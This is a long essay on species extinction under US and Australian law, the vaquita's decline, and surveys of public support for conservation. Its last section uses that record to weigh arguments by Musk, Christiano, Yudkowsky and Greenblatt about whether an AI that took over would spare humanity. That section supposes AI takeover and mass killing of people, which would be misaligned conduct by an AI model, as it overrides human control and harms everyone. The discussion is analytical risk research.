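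1,747 × 0.67 × 0.25 ≈ 293,

which is close to the published figure. Leaving out the 97 lost or possibly lost species would give 276.

The answer moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Expected extinctions without the Act |
|---|---|
| 67% risk per century, 25 years of protection | 293 |
| 67% risk per century, 45 years of protection | 527 |
| 67% risk per century, compounded yearly over 25 years | about 420 |
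| 33% risk per century, 25 years of protection | 144 |
| 10% risk per century, 25 years of protection | 44 |

Compounding the extinction risk is arguably the more natural approach. The IUCN's threshold for an endangered species is a 20% chance of extinction within 20 years, which compounds to 67% over a century. A species facing that risk has about a 24% chance of dying out in the first 25 years, more than the 17% that the formula assumes, so Greenwald and colleagues were cautious on this point. The 10% in the last row is the IUCN's threshold for a "vulnerable" species, a milder category that may better describe some of the species on the American list.

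Greenwald and colleagues changed their estimate once before publication. Their first draft put the number of prevented extinctions at 465 and counted five confirmed extinctions instead of four. One reviewer of that draft found the results defensible, but the other was "not convinced" and raised two problems with the formula (PeerJ, *Review History*, 2019).

The simpler problem was time. The reviewer suspected that the draft credited every species with 45 years of protection, although the government had listed many of them much later, and suggested a separate calculation for each species. The published version uses the average of 25 years instead. Because the formula only multiplies, this gives the same total as adding up the species one by one, so the change answers the objection. (Swapping 45 years for 25 would have cut 465 to 258, not 291, so the researchers must have changed something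 else as well.)

The other, harder problem is that the IUCN's categories may not match the Act's. The IUCN sorts species by numerical criteria, such as population size and rate of decline, while the Act defines "endangered" and "threatened" only in general words. The reviewer said that the researchers had to test whether the categories match, not assume it. Greenwald and colleagues responded with indirect evidence that most species have tiny populations when the government lists them, and that the two lists overlap heavily. This makes a high extinction risk plausible for many endangered species, but it is much less convincing as evidence that every threatened species faces one. The journal's editor accepted the revision without sending it back to the reviewer, so there is no record of whether the reviewer was satisfied.

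Both versions of the formula also count every avoided extinction as an effect of the Act. The bald eagle owes much of its recovery to the 1972 ban on the pesticide DDT, and state governments, zoos and private landowners have kept other species alive. The matched comparison by Ferraro and colleagues found that listing without substantial funding did not help species, which is hard to reconcile with a method that assumes the same benefit for every listed species.

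The Center for Biological Diversity has an obvious interest in a large number, and its researchers declared their employer in the paper. Their count of extinctions is easier to trust than their estimate of extinctions prevented, because anyone can check the published list of species and its sources, while the estimate depends on a risk that nobody has measured. A range of several dozen to several hundred extinctions prevented seems fair.

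### Why "99% saved" does not mean "99% secure"

The same paper is the source of the often repeated claim that the Act has saved more than 99% of the species it protects. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2023) used the figure when it announced that it was removing 21 species from the list as extinct.

The percentage counts only the four confirmed extinctions, which are 0.24% of the 1,676 species left after excluding the 71 that had vanished before listing. Adding the 22 possibly extinct species raises the loss to 1.6% and lowers the survival rate to 98.4%. Including the 71 as well would bring the total to 97 of 1,747 species and lower the survival rate to 94.4%.

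The researchers assume that about 17% of listed species would have died out without the Act. If that is right, the Act raised survival from 83% to 98% or 99%. That is a large effect, but most of the surviving species would have survived anyway, so it is also wrong to say that the Act "saved" 99 of every 100.

The 39 recoveries are about 2% of the species examined, and opponents of the Act cite this as proof of failure. Greenwald and colleagues reply that most species have not had enough time to recover. An earlier study found that listed birds had been protected for 36 years on average, while their recovery plans expected recovery to take 63. The reply is reasonable, but it also limits the 99% claim, because those species have had too little time to die out as well.

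Some species survive only because people look after them constantly. In the 1980s biologists caught every remaining California condor and bred the birds in captivity, and the released birds still need treatment for lead poisoning. A Hawaiian program looks after plant species with fewer than 50 individuals left. It has brought 177 species into cultivation and fenced out the animals that eat them. In 2019 it faced a budget cut of roughly 70%, which Greenwald and colleagues thought could mean the loss of dozens of plant species. The 99% of species counted as saved includes those that depend on this kind of care.

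The counts also allow a rough estimate of the yearly risk of extinction, called h in the earlier arithmetic of repeated tests. Protecting 1,676 species for an average of 25 years gives about 41,900 species-years. Four losses in that time imply a risk of about one in 10,500 a year, and 26 losses imply about one in 1,600. A species would have a 91% chance of lasting a thousand years at the lower rate and a 54% chance at the higher rate. Both chances are probably too high, because the ten-year rule leaves recent losses out of the count and because the condor and the fenced plants would be at far greater risk if the funding stopped.

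### The 2023 removals and the changing totals

In October 2023 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service removed 21 species from the endangered species list because they were extinct (*Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Removal of 21 Species*, 2023). They were ten birds (eight from Hawaii, the bridled white-eye from Guam, and Bachman's warbler), eight freshwater mussels, two fish and a fruit bat. The Service had proposed removing 23. It kept a Hawaiian plant on the list after new surveys, and it postponed a decision on the ivory-billed woodpecker because scientists disagreed about whether the evidence showed it was extinct.

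The rule recorded extinctions that had happened years earlier. The Scioto madtom, a small Ohio catfish, was last seen in 1957, sixteen years before Congress passed the Act. Of the Hawaiian birds, the po'ouli, a forest bird from Maui, was seen most recently, in 2004. In 1997 searchers had found only three po'ouli, each in a separate territory. The Washington Times (2023) quoted Martha Williams, who then ran the Service, as saying that federal protection had come "too late to reverse these species' decline". Most of the 21 species were already very rare when the government listed them, and some may already have been extinct.

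These removals explain why published totals look so different.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 4 | Listed species confirmed extinct and last seen after listing, as of 2019 |
| 26 | The same, plus possibly extinct species |
| 32 | Species the government has taken off the list as extinct |
| 47 | Species that died out while waiting for a decision on listing, as of 2019 |
| 97 | All listed species extinct or possibly extinct, whenever last seen, as of 2019 |

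The figure of 32 comes from *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not* (Bittel, 2026), written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. It matches the 11 species that the government had removed from the list as extinct by 2019 plus the 21 it removed in 2023. The increase from four to 32 doesn't mean that 28 more species died out in between, because many of the 32 had disappeared before listing and the government waits years before it declares a species extinct. It waits partly because keeping a missing species on the list costs little and protects it if somebody finds it.

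Counts of recovered species also vary, from 39 in 2019 to 54 in a later count by Eberhard and colleagues. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reported more than 100 in 2023 because it included species that had improved only enough to move from endangered to threatened. Removals from the list have continued since. The Service's *Removal of the Dwarf-flowered Heartleaf from the List* (2025) concerned a plant whose threats had receded. In 2026 the Service announced the recovery of the wood stork, whose numbers had fallen by more than 75% between the 1930s and its listing in 1984.

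A species can also leave the list without recovering or dying out. In February 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) removed two populations of the lesser prairie-chicken, a grouse of the southern plains, because a court had ordered it to. A count that treats every removal other than an extinction as a success would include this one.

### Three Australian extinctions

The American counts show how many species went extinct but give little information about why. The best source on causes is *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings* (2017), in which Woinarski, Garnett and colleagues investigated three Australian extinctions between 2009 and 2014 as a coroner would investigate a death. They set out how each species died out and then judged which failures had contributed.

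The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small insect-eating bat on an Australian island in the Indian Ocean, was common until the mid-1980s. It then declined steadily, probably because of introduced predators such as the wolf snake and the giant centipede. The government listed it as endangered in 2001 and as critically endangered in 2006. Researchers tracked the decline closely, but in 2008 the government's main environmental grant program turned down their request for money to find the cause. In January 2009 researchers and conservation groups made a formal appeal for a captive breeding colony, and the government took six months to agree. By then probably only one bat was left, and nobody could catch it. The last record of the species is from 26 August 2009.

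Economic pressure may have contributed in this case, because phosphate mining had cleared about a quarter of the island. Woinarski and colleagues judged that the clearing may have weakened the population but was unlikely to have been pivotal. A national park covered 63% of the island, and the bats declined as fast inside it as outside. Mining pressure had not removed the park's protection, but the park did not protect the bats from a snake.

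The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent, lived only on a five-hectare island between Australia and New Guinea. The island rises no more than three metres above the sea, and there was no competing demand for the land. Several hundred melomys lived there in the late 1970s and about 90 in 1998. The Australian government listed the species as endangered in 2000, and surveyors recorded only 12 in 2004. Storm surges, made worse by rising seas, probably killed the last of them, and the species may be the first mammal driven to extinction by human-caused climate change.

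The obvious remedy was a breeding colony somewhere safer, but officials in Queensland's environment department disliked captive breeding and refused to accept a recovery plan that included it. The national government agreed to leave it out. Woinarski and colleagues found no record of any work to conserve the animal beyond writing the plan. In 2013 the government rejected an application to fund the first substantial project, but the animal had last been seen in 2009, so the money would have come too late.

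The Christmas Island forest skink, a lizard, was abundant until the late 1980s, but a 1998 survey showed that its population had collapsed. In 2006, the environment department scientist who knew most about the decline tried to nominate the skink for listing, but a superior told him not to. The government listed it in January 2014, when a captive female was the last or nearly the last skink alive, and the last one died that May. The skink was legally protected as a species for four months, though most of its range had been inside a national park for decades.

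| | Pipistrelle | Melomys | Forest skink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of listing | 2001 | 2000 | 2014 |
| Last known alive | August 2009 | 2009 | May 2014 |
| Probable killer | Introduced predators | Storm surges | Introduced predators |
| Part played by competing land use | Mining, not pivotal | None found | Mining, not pivotal |
| Part played by lack of money | Likely major | Likely major | Likely major |

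Opportunity cost explains none of the three extinctions. The government failed to provide the money and attention the species needed, which was probably not much. Woinarski and colleagues suspect that officials were rationing a small budget and gave the lowest priority to obscure animals with many close relatives. The department did breed two other Christmas Island lizards in captivity, where both survive after dying out in the wild.

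Australian law contributed to these extinctions by focusing on the wrong threat. It lets the environment minister refuse new developments that might harm a listed species, but no developer was threatening these animals. The law also did not oblige anyone to carry out a recovery plan, and letting a species die out was not an offence.

These findings are expert judgments based partly on unpublished accounts from people who had tried to save the animals. Woinarski and colleagues also studied only three species, all of which went extinct, so their study can't show how many other Australian species, if any, suffered the same neglect and survived.

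### The vaquita and the price of a swim bladder

The vaquita, the world's smallest porpoise, lives only in the northern Gulf of California in Mexico. It isn't extinct, but it shows how high prices can endanger a protected species. Vaquitas drown in gillnets, long walls of nylon mesh that fishers set for shrimp and for fish, including totoaba, which are about the size of a vaquita. Buyers in China prize the totoaba's swim bladder as a medicine, and one bladder can sell for up to $10,000 in Asia, according to *World's Rarest Porpoise Battles Extinction As Mexico Shrinks Protected Area* (Martinez and Morland, 2026).

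The population estimates below are those in La Razón's *Reducen 86% área de restricción pesquera en último refugio de la vaquita* (2026).

| Year | Estimated vaquitas | Average yearly decline since the previous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 567 | |
| 2008 | 245 | 7% |
| 2015 | 59 | 18% |
| 2025 | 7 to 10 | 16–19% |

The 2025 figure covers the animals in one study area, and the scientists gave that range a 67% probability. The figure is not a complete census, according to Infobae's *Gobierno de México confirma la reducción del 86% la zona que protege* (2026). The survey found at least one calf, so the vaquitas are still breeding.

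The vaquita's decline more than doubled in speed after 2008, and Chinese demand for totoaba surged in the early 2010s. The timing is consistent with higher totoaba prices speeding the decline, but it can't prove that they did, because prices in the illegal trade are poorly known and the vaquita population was already shrinking by 7% a year before 2008. At that rate, it would have fallen from 567 animals in 1997 to about 70 by 2025 even without demand for totoaba bladders.

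In Clark's and Berck's models, a hunted species gets some protection because its last few animals are expensive to find. Vaquitas lack this protection because they are caught by accident in nets set for shrimp and totoaba. Fishers keep setting the nets as long as those catches last, and the danger to each vaquita does not fall as the population shrinks.

Mexico had banned totoaba fishing in 1975 (Commission for Environmental Cooperation, *Marsouin du golfe de Californie*), and it responded to the decline with stricter rules. In April 2015 it suspended gillnet fishing by small boats in the northern gulf (Diario Oficial de la Federación, *Acuerdo por el que se suspende temporalmente la pesca comercial*, 2015). Semarnat (2024), the environment ministry, says the government extended that ban three times in 2017 and then made it permanent. A September 2020 agreement prohibited gillnets across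 11,106 square kilometres and closed a 225-square-kilometre core, the Zero Tolerance Area, to all fishing.

Legal protection therefore grew stronger while the price was high, but in practice it hardly existed outside the core. Excélsior's *Reducen 86% polígono de protección para la vaquita marina* (2026) describes research by the fisheries consultant Juan Manuel García Caudillo, who compared average yearly catches before and after the ban. The shrimp catch was 1.5 times as large afterwards, the catch of chano, a kind of croaker, five times, and that of sierra, a mackerel, 22 times. Fishers never took up the gear meant to replace gillnets, so he concluded that gillnets had remained in use throughout.

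A rough calculation shows why the same law and level of policing protect a species less when prices rise. Suppose that a fisher earns $3,000 for a bladder and stands to lose $30,000 in boat, nets and fines if a patrol catches him. Poaching pays as long as the chance of capture is below 10% for each bladder. If the price doubles, either the chance of capture or the penalty has to double to deter him as much as before.

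In October 2026 the government brought the law closer to actual practice. New rules cut the area closed to gillnets by 86%, to 1,562 square kilometres, and opened a transit corridor for boats through the Zero Tolerance Area. SDP Noticias' *¿Por qué redujeron la zona protegida de la vaquita marina?* (2026) reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum said the aim was to protect the vaquita and also to let people who had fished there for generations make a living. In her view these people had not caused the decline, but this is only partly right, because shrimp nets also drown vaquitas.

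Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, a marine biologist and leading vaquita expert, defended the change to Martinez and Morland. He said a ban is difficult to enforce over a very large area, parts of which have no recent records of vaquitas, and he hoped a smaller area could concentrate efforts to save them. Gerardo Ceballos, a biologist at Mexico's national university, countered in the same report that the government lacked the means to enforce the rules even in the smaller area and was giving in to interested groups. CIRVA (2026), the international scientific committee that advises on the vaquita's recovery, had said in April that it had "serious reservations" about parts of the plan, although the government presented the rules as following the committee's advice.

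Rojas-Bracho's argument depends on officials enforcing the smaller ban, and within days that enforcement was in doubt. Fishers in San Felipe blocked roads for a week. Excélsior's *¡Ganan los pescadores!, se reduce más el polígono de protección de vaquita* (2026) reports that on October 18, after a meeting with federal officials, their leaders announced that they could keep using gillnets everywhere outside the Zero Tolerance Area. If that understanding holds, gillnets will in practice be banned in only 2% of the area that the 2020 agreement covered. According to Infobae, all three vaquitas that observers saw in May 2026 were outside the Zero Tolerance Area.

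The vaquita's protections failed because the bladder trade rewards poachers and an effective gillnet ban would take away most of the legal income of two fishing towns. As with the Brazilian parks that lost their status after settlers had cleared them, enforcement failed years before the law was weakened. The vaquita still survives, though, and Rojas-Bracho thinks that the few remaining would have a good chance of rebuilding the species if nobody killed any more of them.

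### Delay, neglect, non-enforcement and sacrifice

Most of the protected species that have gone extinct in the United States received protection too late. Of the 97, 71 were last seen before they were listed, and another 13 had fewer than 100 individuals left when protection began. Together they account for 84 of the extinctions, or 87%.

Cost often causes the delay in listing. Companies and governments had dammed and dredged the rivers of the Southeast for power and shipping before the government listed any of the mussels there, so the law came too late to protect them from the dams. Ando found that opponents have also slowed listings. But conservationists can sometimes save a very small population, as they did when they rebuilt the Mauritius kestrel, a falcon, from two pairs. Some of the 13 species that the government listed too late might have survived if it had then acted quickly and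 spent more, so their extinctions were partly due to neglect.

Neglect is the usual explanation for the Australian extinctions and for the four American ones that Greenwald and colleagues call true failures. It can happen whatever protection costs, and little-known animals seem most vulnerable to it. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that recovery funding is roughly 3% of the amount called for in the government's recovery plans.

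The failure to enforce protections threatens the vaquita, and poaching had much the same effect on Oman's oryx. Non-enforcement accounts for few of the extinctions in the American and Australian records, but both countries are rich and have working courts, so it may well be more common elsewhere.

Extinctions that a government knowingly accepted so that something more valuable could go ahead are the hardest kind to find. Congress came close when it approved the Tellico Dam, but the snail darter survived. The Gulf exemption of 2026 leaves Rice's whale at greater risk, but the species still survives. None of the extinctions that Woinarski and colleagues examined was of this kind, and Greenwald and colleagues did not sort their 97 cases by motive.

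Officials have little reason to write such a decision down, so the record may understate how often they make one. The order not to nominate the forest skink became public only because the scientist who had received it described it in 2014, after the species was extinct. Mexico's fisheries agency has sealed its information about the vaquita for 12 years, according to *Día Internacional de la Vaquita Marina, nada que celebrar* (Méndez, 2026).

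## Surveys and experiments on whether public support survives a stated price

A government can weaken a law while most people still approve of it. In June 2026, while US agencies were preparing to stop treating habitat destruction as harm, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for the National Parks Conservation Association, a campaign group. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reports that 85% of them supported the Endangered Species Act's protections for species in parks. A law can also stay in force after the public loses interest in it, because repeal takes effort.

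Whether protection laws last is therefore an unreliable guide to the conservation ethic, the motive to keep other species in existence. Most direct evidence about that motive comes from surveys, few of which mention what protection costs.

### What the polls ask

Vucetich, Bruskotter and colleagues (2025), in *Support for the US Endangered Species Act Is High and Steady*, combined six national surveys from 1996 to 2025. On average, about 84% of people supported the Act and 12% opposed it, with no clear trend in either figure. Their own online survey, in January 2025, reached 1,434 adults.

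| Survey | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | "In the best interests of the nation, the Endangered Species Act should be . . ." | Revoked, weakened, unchanged, strengthened |
| 2011, 2014, 2015 | Whether the respondent supports the Act, after a one-sentence description of it | Five points, from strongly oppose to strongly support |
| 2018 | "Are you supportive of the Endangered Species Act?" | Six points |
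| 2025 | The same | Seven points |

None of these questions mentions a cost. The description in the second row says that the Act protects wildlife, plants and fish in danger of extinction, but not what it requires of landowners or dam builders. Opposition was highest in 1996 and 2018, when respondents could not choose a neutral answer, so some people now counted as neutral may lean against the law.

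Poll sponsors can get different headlines by changing the question. In July 2015 Defenders of Wildlife announced that 90% of American voters supported the Endangered Species Act (*New National Poll Finds 90 Percent of American Voters Support the Endangered*, 2015). Two months later the Farm Bureau, a farmers' lobby, cited a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted to "modernize" the Act (Davis, *Poll Shows Support for Change to Endangered Species Act*, 2015). Both results may be accurate, since "modernize" can mean almost anything. In the Farm Bureau's poll, 62% wanted the Act to help species recover, which a conservationist could also endorse.

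Support for the Act crosses political lines. Opposition among conservatives fell from 15.1% in 2014 to 6.4% in 2025, and 76% of people who called themselves extremely conservative supported it. Vucetich and colleagues also found no difference between city, suburban and rural residents. That result is limited evidence about people who pay for protection, because most rural Americans own no old pines or grazing land that a listed species might use, and a sample of 1,434 would include very few who do.

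The 2025 survey came close to asking about cost when it asked how to divide the effort if there isn't enough money to protect every endangered species. 78% of respondents preferred to make it illegal to kill or harm any endangered species and add further protection as money allowed, while the rest preferred to protect some species fully and others not at all. The majority's choice resembles the present system, in which many listed species get legal protection but almost no money.

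*Support for the U.S. Endangered Species Act over time and space* (Bruskotter, Vucetich and colleagues, 2018) tested whether protecting unpopular animals reduces support for the law. Some conservationists had feared that long protection of wolves would breed resentment of the Act, according to Mountain Journal's *Actually, Most Americans Support The Endangered Species Act*. The study used a 2014 survey of 1,287 people to compare three regions with different experience of protected wolves. Support for the Act, attitudes to wolves and trust in the Fish and Wildlife Service were about the same in all three.

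This is good evidence against a general backlash. It is weaker evidence about ranchers, because a region's average would barely change if every sheep farmer there turned against the law. European livestock farmers won weaker protection for the wolf even though they too were a small minority.

Vucetich and colleagues conclude that wealthy interests drive the attempts to weaken the Act against the public's wishes, and they suggest calling this corruption. Lobbying probably explains a lot, as the delays in listing species suggest. But the polls can't show that the public would reject the changes if it knew the price, because the pollsters didn't give respondents a price.

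### Putting a price in the question

Economists use contingent valuation to study how price affects support. Researchers describe a protection and ask people what they would pay for it in taxes or higher prices, as the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* explains. Some surveys ask for an amount. Others give each respondent one price to accept or reject and vary the price between groups, which shows how quickly support falls as the cost rises.

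In 1996, John Loomis and Douglas White published the first large review of surveys asking what households would pay to protect rare species. The yearly amounts households said they would pay ranged from about $6 for the striped shiner, a small fish, to about $95 for the northern spotted owl. *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species* (Richardson and Loomis, 2009) updated the review and found that newer studies generally gave higher amounts. It also included a statistical model that predicts payments from features such as the type of species and the change in its population. The model's predictions differed from the original studies' estimates by 34–45% on average.

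*The worth of wildlife*, a more recent review by the economist David Pannell and colleagues, covers 109 estimates from 47 studies in 19 countries. The average household would pay $414 for a threatened species, counting all future payments at their present value.

On these figures almost any protection is worth its cost. At $95 from each of roughly 100 million American households, protecting the spotted owl would have been worth $9.5 billion a year in the 1990s. But the amounts can't be added up across species. A household that paid $414 for each of the 1,682 species now on the US list would owe about $696,000, more than most families own. Part of the excess is because researchers have tended to ask about well-known animals. The rest is probably because they ask about each species as if it were the only one that needed money.

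### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known test of what these answers mean followed the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Exxon expected the government to use survey values in its claim for damages, so it paid economists to examine the method. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey that asked shoppers at two malls what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the program would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

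The three groups gave essentially the same answer, with averages usually quoted as $80, $78 and $88. That works out to 4 cents per bird in the smallest program and less than a twentieth of a cent in the largest. A companion experiment comparing a program to reduce the harm from small oil spills with one that covered all spills had similar results.

Exxon stood to benefit from this result, but Desvousges wrote in 2010 that it surprised him, because he had designed the survey expecting it to pass such a simple test. In 1993, a panel of experts advising the US government took the problem seriously enough to require that later surveys show whether answers change with the size of the harm.

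Critics have since suggested reasons why the shoppers' answers may have been sensible. The questionnaire also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2% of the bird population. Someone who cared about the flocks' survival rather than individual birds could reasonably treat all three as small. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, adds in the 2010 edition that each respondent saw only one number, whereas a customer in a store can compare a small package with a large one. People's answers vary more with size when surveys let them compare options side by side, but those surveys may also overstate by more what people would really pay.

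In Richardson and Loomis's model, the size of the population change also influences payments, so people do respond to scale. They may notice the difference between a slight gain and a full recovery more readily than that between thousands of animals and hundreds of thousands.

Protecting every unlisted American species that may qualify for listing would cost far more than protecting a hundred of them, but if people answer as the shoppers did, they would be willing to pay hardly any more. The public could then approve each protection separately but object to the total cost.

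### When jobs are scarce

Economic downturns also raise the cost of protection, because people have less money to spare and care more about jobs. Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change*, found that when a US state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, they were less likely to think that warming was happening or to support policies against it. An earlier version of the paper reported that Californians in counties with rising unemployment were less likely to name the environment as the most important policy issue.

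These results concern climate change, and support for the Endangered Species Act shows no such dip. About 9% of American workers were unemployed at the time of the 2011 survey, yet Vucetich and colleagues found unusually high opposition only in 1996 and 2018, when unemployment was much lower. Six surveys are too few to rule out a recession effect, but the difference may come from the questions asked. A person who has lost a job can still approve of the Act while caring much less about whether politicians defend it. That change would appear in answers about the most important issue but not in answers about approval.

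### People who refuse to name a price

When a survey offers each person a single price, some respondents say yes however high the price is. Boyle calls this a well-known problem among practitioners, since no household can pay an unlimited amount. Some may be expressing support for a cause without considering the price, and others may believe that no price could justify the loss.

In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca called this second attitude a protected value, meaning one that a person refuses to trade for other things, especially money. They proposed that such values come from rules about actions, such as "do not wipe out a species", rather than judgments about results. People who hold them therefore tend to find a small violation as wrong as a large one, to be angered by proposed trades, and to deny that such trades are ever necessary. This is another possible explanation for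 the bird study, because someone who follows a rule against killing birds has no reason to care how many are at stake.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) studied how firmly people refuse to trade off certain values. They asked 50 students whether any benefit could be great enough to justify each of 13 actions. 36% said never for a dam that threatened many fish with extinction, and 58% said never for cutting every tree in an old-growth forest.

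The interviewer then asked the students to think of a benefit that would make the action acceptable. Of those who had said never, 72% thought of one for the dam and 69% for the forest. But students often kept their refusals even after imagining an exception, and they revised only about 10% of refusals across all 13 actions.

A later experiment with 63 people had a larger effect. Among participants who were asked for counterexamples on half the questions, refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those questions and stayed at about 46% on the others. People who had refused every trade found an exception in about two-thirds of cases, but most of these exceptions exchanged like for like, such as a few species for many. Far fewer involved giving up the thing they valued for a different kind of benefit, although the opportunity cost of a protection is nearly always of a different kind.

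In another of their experiments, people imagined themselves as president and considered cuts to government programs. For 61%, cuts to preventing the loss of endangered species were off limits, though this count included people who only feared that one cut would lead to others. In about two-thirds of cases where two protected programs conflicted, respondents saw nothing immoral in cutting either one. In 23% of these cases they said such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% when they held neither program sacred. People can refuse a trade more easily when they doubt it will ever be necessary, and rising costs tend to remove that doubt.

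The way a trade is described also affects whether people accept it. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) found that some people were more willing to sacrifice a protected value to prevent a loss than to obtain a gain. Officials can often describe the same project either way. In 2026 the US government defended its exemption for Gulf drilling as a way to avoid losing existing oil production, a description that the experiment suggests would meet less resistance than describing it as a gain.

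In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin reversed a result by changing how they asked the question. They told 74 students that a dam threatened 20 species of fish, and that opening it would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Half the students had to name the largest number of downstream extinctions they would accept. Those with protected values named lower numbers than the rest, as if they cared less about the total saved. The other half answered yes or no to a series of cases, from 2 downstream extinctions up to 18. In this group, students with protected values accepted more downstream extinctions than the rest to save the 20 species.

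Bartels and Medin suggest that the first question draws attention to whether to cause any harm, and the second to the balance of harms. They compare this to selling an heirloom. Attachment may make the owner reluctant to sell at any price, but once the owner has decided to sell, it is also a reason to insist on a good price.

Some people's commitment to environmental protection seems quite stable, at least in their stated answers. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) found that people with strong protected values gave the same answers to environmental questions whether the outcomes were described positively or negatively, while the answers of people with few such values shifted. Those with strong values also favoured acting to prevent harm.

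### From answers to conduct

None of these experiments measured what people did afterwards. Baron and Leshner did not study behaviour and assumed that people who hold protected values "violate them in their behavior". Most of their participants were students, who lost nothing by refusing to build a hypothetical dam.

Researchers have compared what people say they would pay with what they actually pay for other goods. Boyle cites a review of 28 such studies in which people typically overstated what they would pay by 35%. At that rate, a household that promised $135 would actually pay about $100, so the exaggeration alone would not make the promises worthless. But researchers can make this comparison only for something they can sell, such as the deer-hunting permits in one early experiment, where people overstated by 0 to 33%. Nobody can sell a household the survival of the spotted owl, and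 a household that pays nothing still benefits if others pay, so the gap may be larger for species.

A vote is closer than a survey to a real test of public support. A national poll before Ecuador's Yasuní referendum would probably have missed the opposition in the oil-producing province, just as the American polls would miss the few thousand timber owners with woodpeckers nearby.

The surveys are strong evidence that most Americans have approved of protecting species for thirty years, but much weaker evidence of how much cost they would bear and keep approving. None of the surveys followed people whose own income fell because of a protection, so landowners who cut their pines early and fishers who kept setting gillnets may well approve of conservation too.

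## What the record implies for relying on an AI to preserve humanity

Some people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans take comfort from conservation. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, has pointed out that people could hunt down every chimpanzee but choose to protect their habitat. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk said he does not expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, but he thinks an AI that wanted to understand the universe would keep people around. In his view, killing them would bring only a "minuscule" increase in the number of robots, and the AI would never see how humanity develops.

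Musk has also drawn the opposite lesson from the apes, and his descriptions are accurate in both cases. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports an earlier interview in which he warned that humans, after becoming far cleverer than the other apes and monkeys, had squeezed them into "a very small habitat".

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* summarizes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's more careful case as the claim that AIs will plausibly be somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals, and describes the dispute over it as unresolved. Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But he also thinks humanity spends well over a millionth of its resources on protecting weaker beings. An AI with only a thousandth of that concern might still spare humanity, because doing so would take perhaps a billionth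 of the resources of a civilization spread across space.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known critics of this hope, doubt that an AI would develop a drive to preserve humanity at all (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025). The conservation record can't settle that, but it offers evidence on whether such a drive would last.

### The price of a little sunlight

The usual example in arguments about cost is an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so the AI would have to leave about that fraction of the sphere open to preserve Earth's daylight.

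Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* disputes some optimists' conclusion that humanity is safe because the solar system has plenty for everyone. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same share of luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. His whole fortune would cover only 2.2 billion such gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. Humanity couldn't buy the sunlight either, because the AI could probably make more with it than people could offer in return. In Swanson's account, wild land that earns its owner nothing is lost for the same reason.

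Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on more than they seem to. An AI would spare humanity if it were willing to give up a larger share of its resources than sparing humanity would take. Yudkowsky is describing an AI that would give up nothing for this purpose, so it would not spare humanity however small that share was. Christiano is arguing that the AI only has to be willing to give up more than something like a billionth. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care, even a small solar system would be enough. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take at least a hundred times as much light, but that is still well under 1%.

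Besides sunlight, c depends on how much preserving humanity would delay an AI's industrial expansion. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and would reduce the resources the AI eventually controls by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might reduce those resources by about a trillionth.

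Greenblatt also lists conditions under which slight concern for people would not be enough. Two of them raise the cost of preserving people, and one of these is impatience. If an AI discounted the future by 5% a year, as a business might, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4% of all the value it could gain, which is nine million times the sunlight share. The discount rate matters as much here as it did for Clark's whales, where an owner would keep the herd at 2% and kill it at 6%.

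Rivalry between AIs can also make sparing humanity a much larger sacrifice. Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one waits a month to spare humanity, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. It loses a third of what it would have had, which is hundreds of millions of times more than a billionth. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover.

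Unlike the cost of most parks, the cost of sparing humanity would be highest at the start. A newly dominant AI would have only Earth's resources, and people would be using many of them. Once its collectors caught 1% of the Sun's light, all the sunlight falling on Earth would equal only about 45 billionths of what they caught. The AI would therefore face the hardest test before anyone had seen it keep a promise that required it to give anything up.

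### Whether a rich agent would feel the cost

People who share Christiano's view often argue that species have died out recently because saving them was inconveniently expensive, and that such costs would be negligible to an AI with a star's worth of energy. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that conservation often loses to other goals and that this may only reflect the limits of human technology.

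The extinction record supports this argument less than one might expect. Neglect explains the three Australian extinctions that Woinarski and colleagues investigated better than opportunity cost does, and nobody else wanted the island where the Bramble Cay melomys lived.

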